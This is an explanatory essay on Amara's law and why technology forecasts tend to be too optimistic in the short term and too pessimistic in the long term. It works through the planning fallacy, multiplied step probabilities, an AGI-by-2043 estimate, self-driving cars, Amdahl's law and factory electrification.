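# Why Technology Forecasts Expect Too Much Soon and Too Little Later

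## The claim and where it comes from

A technology forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, how much of it there will be, or what difference it will make. An old saying about such forecasts is that people expect too much of the near future and too little of the distant one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil gave a reason for each half of the saying, which makes his version more useful than most.

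Kurzweil wrote that people tend to "overestimate what can be achieved in the short term" because they "tend to leave out necessary details", and to expect too little of the long term because they ignore exponential growth. He made two claims about the direction of error and two about its causes, and any of the four could be false while the others hold. A forecaster may list every necessary step and still misjudge the shape of the growth curve, or get the curve right and still leave out many of the steps.

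Kurzweil was mostly interested in the long term. His sentence closes a passage on why long-range forecasts of technical feasibility fall so far short, which he attributes to the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that progress will continue at its current rate. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as about twenty thousand years at the 2001 rate. He mentions the short-term error only in a parenthesis, with no example or argument.

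### Older versions

Kurzweil credited nobody for the sentence, and the idea was decades old when he used it. J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future* that people "overestimate what can be done in one year" and "underestimate what can be done in five or ten years". He introduced the idea as "a modern maxim", so it was already in circulation by then.

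The best-known wording of the claim is Roy Amara's. Amara was an engineer who spent eighteen years at the Stanford Research Institute and in 1970 became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), Boing Boing's obituary, opens with this version: we tend to "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but "underestimate the effect in the long run". Most people now call this Amara's law.

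It is uncertain when Amara first said it. The usual date is 1978, and Futility Closet's *Amara's Law*, a short post that quotes his sentence alongside Licklider's, gives that year without a source. The obituary gives no date, although its writer knew Amara. The best testimony comes from the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Matt Ridley reported Saffo's recollection in a footnote to *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, a newspaper column about the law. Saffo recalled that Amara had voiced the idea long before he and Saffo met, probably in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, but could not name the report. He was sure he had written the saying down in his own research journals in the mid-1980s, but pointed out that these were private and unpublished.

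The exact wording is no more certain than the date. In June 2001 Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future wrote to a newsletter that had credited a version of the saying to Saffo. Dalton said that it was really "Amara's Law" and that people at the institute disagreed about how it went. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, passed the correction on to a mailing list a month later. The version credited to Saffo had "the short-term impact of technological change" where the standard text now has "the effect of a technology". The difference is small, but it makes it unwise to base an argument on Amara's choice of noun.

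Licklider therefore has the earliest firm date. If Saffo's guess about the 1960s is right, Amara may have been saying much the same thing in those years at the Stanford Research Institute, before he joined the group that made him known for it. The idea may not have started with either man. Saffo found vaguer forms of it as far back as the early 1900s, and considered it well established from the early 1960s onward in research on diffusion, the study of how new products and practices spread. He credited Amara with stating it crisply and applying it to business forecasting. By Saffo's account, Amara thought the observation was obvious and was uneasy when others named a law after him.

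Later writers kept adjusting the saying. In an afterword to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates contrasted "the next two years" with the next ten. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, lists this as the first use of his version. Some people credit the saying to Arthur C. Clarke, but Ridley considers that a mistake.

### What each version is about

The versions differ in what people are said to misjudge and how far ahead, but they sound alike, and writers often quote them interchangeably.

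| Version | What people misjudge | Too much expected | Too little expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | what can be done | in one year | in five or ten years |
| Amara, usually 1978 | the effect of a technology | in the short run | in the long run |
| Gates, 1996 | what will happen | in two years | in ten years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | what can be achieved | in the short term | in the long term |
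| Ridley | the impact of an innovation | in the first ten years | by twenty years |

Licklider's maxim is about how much work fits into a period, and it could apply to one person's tasks. Kurzweil was writing about what is feasible. Amara was writing about the effects of technology, which depend on buyers, laws and habits as well as engineering. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) accordingly attributes both errors to focusing on the technology and neglecting the economy it enters. Gates's phrase "what will happen" covers all of these subjects and more.

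A forecaster can correctly judge what is feasible but be much too optimistic about its effect. Imagine someone in 1995 who expected a draft of the human genome by 2000 and many new treatments by 2010. The draft came in 2000, but ten years later, according to Ridley, genomics had produced relatively little of medical use.

Forecasts can also underestimate a technology's effect. MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* illustrates Amara's law with the Global Positioning System. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its military could deliver munitions precisely, and first used them operationally for that purpose in 1991. Someone who foresaw in 1978 exactly how well the satellites would locate a target would still have greatly underestimated their effect, because nobody had yet imagined most of what people now do with them.

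Kurzweil's "can" adds another difficulty, because a forecast of what can happen is harder to score than a forecast of what will happen. If a device fails to appear by the forecast date, a defender of the forecast may reply that it was possible but nobody paid for it.

### Levels, dates and curves

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it concerns. A level forecast gives an amount at a stated date, such as the number of computers on a network in ten years. A date forecast gives the time when an amount will be reached or an event will happen.

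In his essay, Kurzweil wrote that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected machines) in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each equal period, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. The time exponential growth takes to double a quantity is called the doubling time. The number of nodes doubled twice in two years, so its doubling time was one year. Ten such doublings turn 20,000 into 20.48 million, which agrees with Kurzweil's figure of 20 million a decade later.

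A forecaster looks at the network when it has 80,000 nodes and has gained 30,000 a year for the past two years. Using straight-line extrapolation, the forecaster assumes that it will keep gaining 30,000 a year.

| Horizon | Straight-line forecast | Doubling every year | Forecast as a share of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110,000 | 160,000 | 69% |
| 2 years | 140,000 | 320,000 | 44% |
| 8 years | 320,000 | 20,480,000 | 1.6% |

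A signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the plus or minus sign kept. An average of unsigned errors can show that forecasts are bad, but not the direction in which they tend to be wrong, which is what Kurzweil's claim is about. The same mistake can have either sign, depending on whether the forecast is of a level or a date. At eight years, the level forecast is about 20 million nodes too low, so its error is negative. If asked when the network would reach 20.48 million nodes, the same forecaster would have answered "in 680 years". The true answer was eight, so the date error is positive. It is clearer to call a forecast too pessimistic when more happens than was forecast, or it happens sooner, and too optimistic when less happens, or it happens later. Neither term implies that the outcome is good.

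How large the mistake looks also depends on the question. With a starting level L₀ and a doubling time d, the level after a time t is

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d),

and the time needed to reach a level L is

t = d × log₂(L/L₀).

If a level forecast is too low by a factor of k, the real quantity therefore passed the forecast level d × log₂(k) before the forecast date. In the example, the eight-year forecast is too low by a factor of 64, or six doublings, and the table shows that the 320,000 nodes the forecaster expected after eight years were there after two. The 64-fold error in the level is the same error as the six-year error in the timing, so when something doubles quickly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about amounts but only modestly wrong about dates.

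Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the axis stand for equal ratios. The step from 20,000 to 80,000 is as tall as the step from 20 million to 80 million, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. (Straight-line extrapolation always means adding equal amounts, whatever the chart looks like.) Kurzweil used a logarithmic scale to plot the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points still bent upward, and he concluded that the doubling time was itself shrinking. Before 1950 it was three years, and by the time he wrote it was one year.

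In the node example, the straight-line forecast is too low at every horizon, including the shortest. The same is true for any quantity that keeps growing exponentially, because a line drawn from its past growth runs below it from the first day. Neglecting exponential growth can therefore explain why people expect too little later, but not why they expect too much soon, since it lowers short-term forecasts too. If people really do expect too much soon, leaving out details must raise their short-term forecasts by more than neglecting exponential growth lowers them.

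### What would count against the claim

Testing the claim requires written, dated forecasts over a range of horizons, and measured outcomes to compare them with. If the claim is right, forecasts will tend to be too optimistic at short horizons and too pessimistic at long ones. It would count against the claim if forecasts tended to err in the same direction at every horizon, or showed no tendency either way. It would also count against it if the direction of error depended mostly on what was being forecast, such as costs or sales, rather than on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. A single case can't settle the question, because everyone from Licklider on has said only that people "tend to" err in this way.

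The claim is hard to test this way because its terms are vague. Neither Amara nor Kurzweil said how many years the short term lasts, so a defender can call fifteen years "short" when a forecast proves too optimistic and five years "long" when one proves too pessimistic. Ridley did give numbers, reckoning that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, get it about right at fifteen, and expect too little by twenty. His numbers are a guess, but evidence could show them to be wrong.

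Ridley, however, counts time from when the innovation appears, whereas a forecast's horizon is counted from when the forecast is made. The difference matters for one of his own examples. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. That forecast was too pessimistic over a seven-year horizon, so by horizon it counts against the short-term half of the claim. Ridley counts it in favour, because he thinks Amara's law leads people to make such remarks once the first excitement over a technology has died down. Saffo seems to have read the law in a similar way. In a 2005 talk reported in McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005), he tied the direction of planning errors to the stage a technology had reached on its growth curve. It is reasonable to count from either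 the innovation or the forecast, but the two methods test different claims, and someone who switches between them can make almost any wrong forecast fit.

Some of the usual examples are also weaker than they look, because they contain no forecast that can be checked yet. In 2000 Bill Clinton said it was now "conceivable" that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation. Ridley presents this as early hype, but the statement was hedged and had a horizon of two generations, which have not yet passed. The GPS story contains no recorded forecast. The programme came close to cancellation several times in the 1980s, perhaps because people had hoped for too much from it, or perhaps because they had never expected much. The second explanation would contradict the claim that people expect too much in the short term.

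Kurzweil's proposed causes need separate tests, because the pattern could be real even if his explanation is wrong. If forecasters were just as pessimistic in the long term about quantities that never grew exponentially, neglect of exponential growth could not explain their pessimism. Likewise, missing details could not explain forecasters' optimism if they still expected to finish a task too early after writing out every step.

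## How forecasts leave out the steps a task requires

Kurzweil blamed short-term optimism on a kind of omission that psychologists have studied on a small scale. They asked people when they would finish their own work and then recorded when the people finished.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to predict that their own task will take less time than similar tasks have taken, even when they know how long those took. Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They argued that planners think about the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Wishful thinking explains some of this optimism, but people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

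Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the size of the error in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three dates for when the thesis would be ready: a best guess, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

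| Estimate | Average prediction | Average outcome | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% |
| If all went well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 11% |
| If all went badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 49% |

The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Even the worst-case dates were a week too early on average, though the group was so small that this gap could be due to chance. Students who gave later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77), so they knew roughly how they compared with one another, but as a group they were three weeks too optimistic.

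A thesis is an unusually large job, so the researchers next asked 104 students about ordinary tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The students expected to finish academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For other tasks they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74% sure, on average, of finishing academic tasks by the dates they predicted, but did so 37% of the time. Some of the students knew the researchers would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. A wish to look good therefore can't explain the error.

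In a third study, students said aloud whatever came to mind while they predicted when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would carry out the task, 3% about what might go wrong, and 7% about their own past experience. That fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, although students who mentioned the past were not reliably more accurate than those who didn't. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the optimism disappeared when Buehler and his co-authors told students to connect relevant past experience with the new task.

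Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, proposed that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. If so, someone who thinks back to their last project may still underestimate the next one, and would do better to look up the dates.

These findings need some care when applied to technology forecasts. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) distinguish the hours people spend working on a task from the date they finish it. People are more likely to be too optimistic about the date, because it also depends on interruptions, other obligations and procrastination. Much of what a planner omits may therefore lie outside the task, whereas Kurzweil's "necessary details" seem to be parts of it.

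In the last of the 1994 studies, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish made the opposite error and expected the work to take longer than it did. The planning fallacy should therefore affect a company forecasting its own product more than an outsider forecasting the same product. Companies also have another reason to predict early dates. Buehler and colleagues point out that people proposing large construction projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval.

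Kahneman and Tversky observed that planners who allow for slippage rarely allow enough, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter joked about this in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter's law is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. The law is an exaggeration, since about half of the thesis students did finish by their worst-case date. Hofstadter's own example was computer chess. People used to guess that a machine would be world champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, eighteen years after the book came out.

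### Listing the parts

If people finish late because they overlook parts of a job, then listing the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, should lengthen their estimates. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a 2004 experiment in which Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than people who answered straight away.

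How long people expect a task to take depends heavily on which parts of it they think of. Hadjichristidis and his co-authors gave 152 Italian students a printed dictionary entry and asked how long they would need to format a plain text to match it. Students who heard only about the task as a whole estimated 8.5 minutes on average. For the same task, the average was 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, and 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and bold, which are quick. The clearest result was that mentioning an easy part shortened the estimate.

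The same researchers asked another group how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. The average estimate was about 74 minutes when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their running clothes, and about 49 minutes when it mentioned the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The researchers think that people imagine the steps after the one they have in mind more fully than the steps before it. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference. Nobody in these experiments carried out the task, so the experiments show what changes an estimate but not which estimate was most accurate.

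Studies that did compare estimates with outcomes have given mixed results. According to Wiese and colleagues, Kruger and Evans found that unpacking a task reduced optimism, other researchers found that similar methods made no difference, and in some cases drawing up a detailed plan, which describes the work going as intended, made people more optimistic. Wiese and her co-authors asked people to start from the finished task and work backwards. These people predicted later finishing dates in all four experiments, and their predictions were less biased in the one experiment that also recorded when people finished.

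Unpacking also seems to work less well for distant tasks. Moher's doctoral thesis, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, reports that listing the steps lengthens estimates less for these tasks because people think about distant steps more abstractly. Unpacking may therefore be less useful for forecasting a new technology, which usually means looking years ahead. Forecasters also can't list steps that nobody has come across yet. Omitting steps does cause optimism, but people can still expect to finish too early even with a list of the steps in front of them.

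### The chance that everything is ready

Kahneman and Tversky also gave a reason why forecasts are optimistic even when the project is someone else's. Builders finish on time only if materials arrive on schedule, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each delay may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large, and people who judge by intuition don't allow for this enough.

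Suppose that a product needs n components, that each has a probability p of being ready by a certain date, and that the components succeed or fail independently. The probability that all of them are ready is then

P = pⁿ.

If a product needs ten components and each has a 90% chance of being ready in three years, the chance that all ten are ready is 35%. With twenty components it is 12%. A forecaster could correctly judge that each component will very probably be ready and still be wrong to conclude that the product will be. For the product to have a 90% chance, each of the ten components would need a chance of about 99%.

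Independence is a strong assumption. If all the components depended on a single grant, either all or none would be ready, and the chance of having them all would be 90% however many there were. In most projects, components share some causes of delay but not others, so the true figure will usually lie between 90% and the figure for independent components.

The period after the three years is directly relevant to Kurzweil's claim. If a component that is still missing always has the same chance of arriving in the next month, and 90% arrive within three years, then 90% of the rest arrive in the following three years, and so on.

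| Time from now | One component ready | All ten ready | All twenty ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 6 years | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 9 years | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

If a task needs ten components, a forecaster who thought of only one would put the chance of success after three years at 90%, when it is really 35%. The same forecaster would be nearly right about year nine. Omitted steps can therefore explain why forecasts are too optimistic at short horizons and less so at long ones, but not why they would ever be too pessimistic, because leaving out a requirement never makes success look less likely.

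The table assumes that people work on all the components at once. At the rate in the table, a component takes 1.3 years on average, so ten would take thirteen years on average if each had to wait for the one before. If a necessary component turns out to be impossible to make, the product never arrives.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A technology can have all its components and still fail too often to do its job. The same formula applies, with steps in place of components. If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the process succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Improving each step by less than one percentage point therefore cuts the failure rate from 63% to about 10%.

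These failures are hard to see in a demonstration, which is usually much shorter than the real job. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake in about 90% of its attempts. Presenters can also choose easy conditions and try more than once. If they film five attempts at the full 100 steps, they have about a 90% chance of getting at least one perfect run to show.

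Even an honest demonstration of one successful run shows only that a machine can do a job, and gives little information about how often it will. To be 95% confident that a step works more than 99% of the time, an engineer needs to see it work about 300 times in a row. For 99.9%, the number is about 3,000.

Unreliable steps matter less when a machine can notice its mistakes and try again. If it catches every failed step and gets one more independent attempt, a step that works 99% of the time becomes one that works 99.99% of the time, and the 100-step process succeeds on 99% of its runs. Forecasters should therefore worry more about unreliable steps in tasks where mistakes are hard to detect or undo, such as driving, where a collision can't be reversed, than in programming, where a failed program can usually be run again.

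### Other routes to the same goal

Multiplying probabilities in this way can make almost any invention look hopeless, including many that succeeded. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one approach to work, so a critic who finds a step that will probably fail in the current design has not shown that the goal is out of reach. A critic of the Wright brothers could have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, and still wrong to conclude that people would never fly. People now fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets.

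Suppose that there are three independent routes to a goal and that each has the 35% chance of the ten-component product. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.35)³,

or about 72%. According to Gwern, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme took advantage of this by pursuing several difficult methods in parallel, in the expectation that at least one would work.

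The 72% also assumes that the three routes succeed or fail independently. If all three share five of their ten components, the chance falls to 55%, because a failure in any of those five blocks every route. Alternatives raise the chance of success more when engineers can swap them in one component at a time. Two separate designs, each with ten components at 90%, give a 58% chance that at least one works. A single design in which every component has an independent, equally reliable substitute has a 90% chance of working.

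Gwern accepts some arguments that a goal is out of reach because a single step fails. If a goal would break the laws of thermodynamics, no alternative route will help. A goal may also depend on one step for which nobody has a substitute. Gwern compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen variants. Iterated embryo selection requires scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations, and probably only one procedure works. Genome synthesis builds the DNA from scratch and has many competing methods. Gwern expected synthesis to arrive first, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

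Finding a substitute takes time, so the length of the horizon matters here too. A company that promises a product for next year is relying on a particular design, and one missing component will probably make the product late. Gwern grants that listing the ways a design might fail helps the engineers working on it, but whether anybody will reach the goal in ten years is a different question. Someone who assumes that the present design is the only possible one will tend to be too pessimistic about the distant future. That assumption would have this effect even if nothing grew exponentially, so it is a rival to Kurzweil's explanation of why forecasts expect too little later.

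### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the multiplication to a twenty-year forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote the paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

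| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
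| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, though most of the individual estimates are fairly high and none is low enough on its own to make the outcome nearly impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They named two mistakes that could make their framework unfair and responded to both.

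Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the steps a task requires can make two mistakes. The first is to ignore parallel routes. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" answers that its steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. Its one firm technical commitment, which it defends over many pages, is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories. The second mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. A world that has already invented AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the present world does, so the probability for that step has to be higher than today's conditions suggest. The paper says that its estimates allow for this. It also raises the risks of war and regulation because it expects governments to react strongly to AGI.

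These replies are reasonable, but they do not make the result robust. The ten estimates have the same product as ten steps at 58% each. If the right figure were 80% each, the product would be 11%, about 27 times as high. A small bias towards caution at every step therefore greatly lowers the answer, and people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which seven or eight surprising things have already happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10%. That difficulty may result as much from how people fill in such lists as from the prospects for AI.

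The product also depends heavily on the row for running costs, and would be 2.5% without it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that row's probability on the human brain, whose computing power they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. That wide range allows for very different designs, but it still starts from the brain, much as critics of flying machines started from the bird's wing. Nobody yet knows how much computing power the most efficient design would need.

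Other rows describe delays more than permanent obstacles. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of AI chips for years without preventing transformative AGI in 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to count such a war against the 2043 date, and they gave much higher probabilities for later dates. They also expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the twenty years, so their 0.4% was not a forecast of slow progress in AI.

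### Self-driving cars

Allyn-Feuer had reasoned similarly about self-driving cars, over a much shorter horizon. In 2016 several large car companies said they would have Level 4 cars on the market by 2021. A Level 4 car drives itself without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. Ford, for example, announced in August 2016 that it would put such a car, with no steering wheel or pedals, into a ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford did not do so, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the driving system.

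In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, Allyn-Feuer says he predicted in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be in commercial use, or close to it, by 2021 because of "the long tail of unusual situations". He chose this example as evidence of good judgement, and he mentions that some of his other predictions turned out less well. Even this one was not quite right, because Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The car companies were too optimistic about their own products, but a prediction that a commercial Level 4 service would exist somewhere by 2021 would have been correct.

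The long tail is a problem of omitted steps in which each step is very small. If there are a thousand kinds of odd event on the road, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average, it will meet one of them about every thousand miles. Engineers who teach the car to handle one kind will have removed a thousandth of the problem. A demonstration drive of twenty miles would probably include none of them. Nobody in 2016 could have listed them all, because nobody thinks of many of them until a car meets them.

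By late 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week, and its own analyses found that its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But the cars still made mistakes in less common situations. In Austin, Texas, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries, and it issued a software recall in December 2025.

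A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still make a mistake near a school bus that no sensible driver would make. In a service that gives 300,000 rides a week, a mistake made on one ride in 100,000 happens three times a week. Under the definition of Level 4, a company can avoid some hard situations by keeping its cars out of the places where they occur, which is an alternative route of the kind Gwern describes. A forecast of driverless taxis in some cities can therefore come true long before a forecast of cars that drive themselves anywhere.

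## Why a working technology can have little effect at first

A technology can do its job reliably and still change little, because its job is usually one part of a longer process. A driverless taxi replaces the driver, but somebody still has to clean, charge and repair the car. How much the whole process improves depends heavily on the parts the technology leaves unchanged.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a process takes one unit of time and that a new tool makes a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole process therefore runs

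1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. He argued in 1967 that extra processors would do little for the parts of a program that have to run one after another.

The table gives the results for a tool 100 times as fast as what it replaces, and for one that takes no time.

| Share of the old time that the tool covers | Speed-up with s = 100 | Speed-up with an instant tool |
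|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

When the tool covers half of a process, the whole process runs only twice as fast, though someone who has watched the tool at work might expect it to run 50 times as fast. A better tool would hardly help, because the uncovered half has become the bottleneck, the part that limits the output of the whole process however much the other parts improve.

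Steady gains in coverage therefore have small effects early and large ones late. Suppose that coverage rises from 0% to 100% at five percentage points a year, and that an enthusiastic forecaster expects the speed of the process to increase each year by half its original value.

| Year | Coverage | Actual speed-up | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 75% | 3.9 | 8.5 |
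| 18 | 90% | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 19 | 95% | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 11.0 |

The forecast is too optimistic for eighteen years and too pessimistic after that. Coverage grows in a straight line and the tool never improves, so Amdahl's law can produce both of the errors Kurzweil describes without any exponential trend.

It does so only under three conditions. First, the forecaster has to be thinking of the tool's speed, not the speed of the whole process. Someone who saw in year ten that the process had sped up from 1.0 to 2.0 would expect 3.0 by year twenty and would be too pessimistic all along. Second, the tool has to be much faster than what it replaces. If it were only twice as fast (s = 2), the process would be 1.3 times as fast at the halfway point and twice as fast at the end, with no late surge. Third, coverage has to keep rising. If it stalled at 95%, as it might because the last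 few steps are often the hardest to automate, the process would stay at about seventeen times its old speed.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model, includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up science. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present AI capabilities and rises to as much as fifteen or sixteen times its old level if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Amdahl's formula with s = 100 gives the same figures for coverage of about 50% and 94%. Anthropic's researchers present their results as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. Statistics and computer science also involve little physical work. Across the sciences, researchers hardly used Claude for the tasks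 least suited to AI, which included most physical tasks.

### Steps that depend on one another

Amdahl's law is about time, but the steps of a process also affect how much the others are worth. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled this with a formula named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the malfunction of one kind in cold weather destroyed it. If one leaves out machinery and other capital, expected output in Kremer's model is

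n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everybody works perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's full value that is left, on average, after a worker has done that task. Kremer assumed that quantity can't make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

A process of a hundred fairly reliable steps often fails because the steps' chances of success multiply together. Kremer adds that the same kind of multiplication affects incentives. If everyone in an economy became half as good at two tasks, such as accounting and machine maintenance, output would fall by 75%. The reward for doing any other task better would also fall by 75%, so people would put less effort into learning those other tasks.

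The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to buy a new tool. Suppose that a product needs ten tasks, each with a q of 80%, and that a tool raises one of them to 99%. Output rises from 11% of its maximum to 13%. If the other nine tasks were already at 99%, the same tool would raise output from 73% to 90%, a gain almost seven times as large. A firm can therefore have a good reason to ignore a working tool and then buy it ten years later, even if the tool hasn't improved, because the firm's other tasks have.

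Kremer wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others and why firms tend to pair skilled workers with each other. He did not test his model on the spread of new technologies, and he acknowledged that each fact he listed in its favour could have other causes. This report uses the model to show that slow adoption need not come from ignorance or stubbornness.

### Electric motors in factories

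The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, used it in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article on David's paper. By then only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

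The motors' share passed 50% by 1919. Devine (1983) put it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

Slow adoption explains only part of the delay. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) looked at total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labour inputs) in US manufacturing. It grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups. Electric motors already drove half of the machinery when that surge began, so it mattered how factories used them as well as how many they had.

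In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Factories had several floors so that the machines could be close to the engine. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement. Under "group drive", each motor turned a shaft that ran a group of machines, which saved some energy but changed the work little.

Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange the machines in the order the work followed. Materials moved faster and with less doubling back, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Most of these savings came from steps that a motor doesn't perform, so someone who knew exactly how good motors would become could still have missed them.

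Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, partly because political changes freed the utilities from regulation by town governments. Good conditions for investment in the 1920s then made new plants worth building.

Electrification was also only one cause of the productivity surge. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States, but war and then legislation stopped them. After 1920, the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright concluded that the surge came from the combination of electrification and these largely independent changes in the labor market,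 so even a perfect forecast of electrification would have missed some of it.

In this history, a long period of small effects came before a large one, as Kurzweil's claim requires. But it includes no forecasts, so it can't show that people in the 1880s expected too much or that people in 1900 expected too little. The delay was also far longer than in Ridley's version of the claim, in which people expect too much for the first ten years. Ten years after the first factory motor was 1894, a quarter of a century before the surge. David later defended the comparison with computers against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. But a forecaster can't use even a good comparison with electricity to work out how many years another technology will need.

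### What productivity statistics miss

David was addressing a puzzle often called the Solow paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that some of the missing productivity was due to measurement error.

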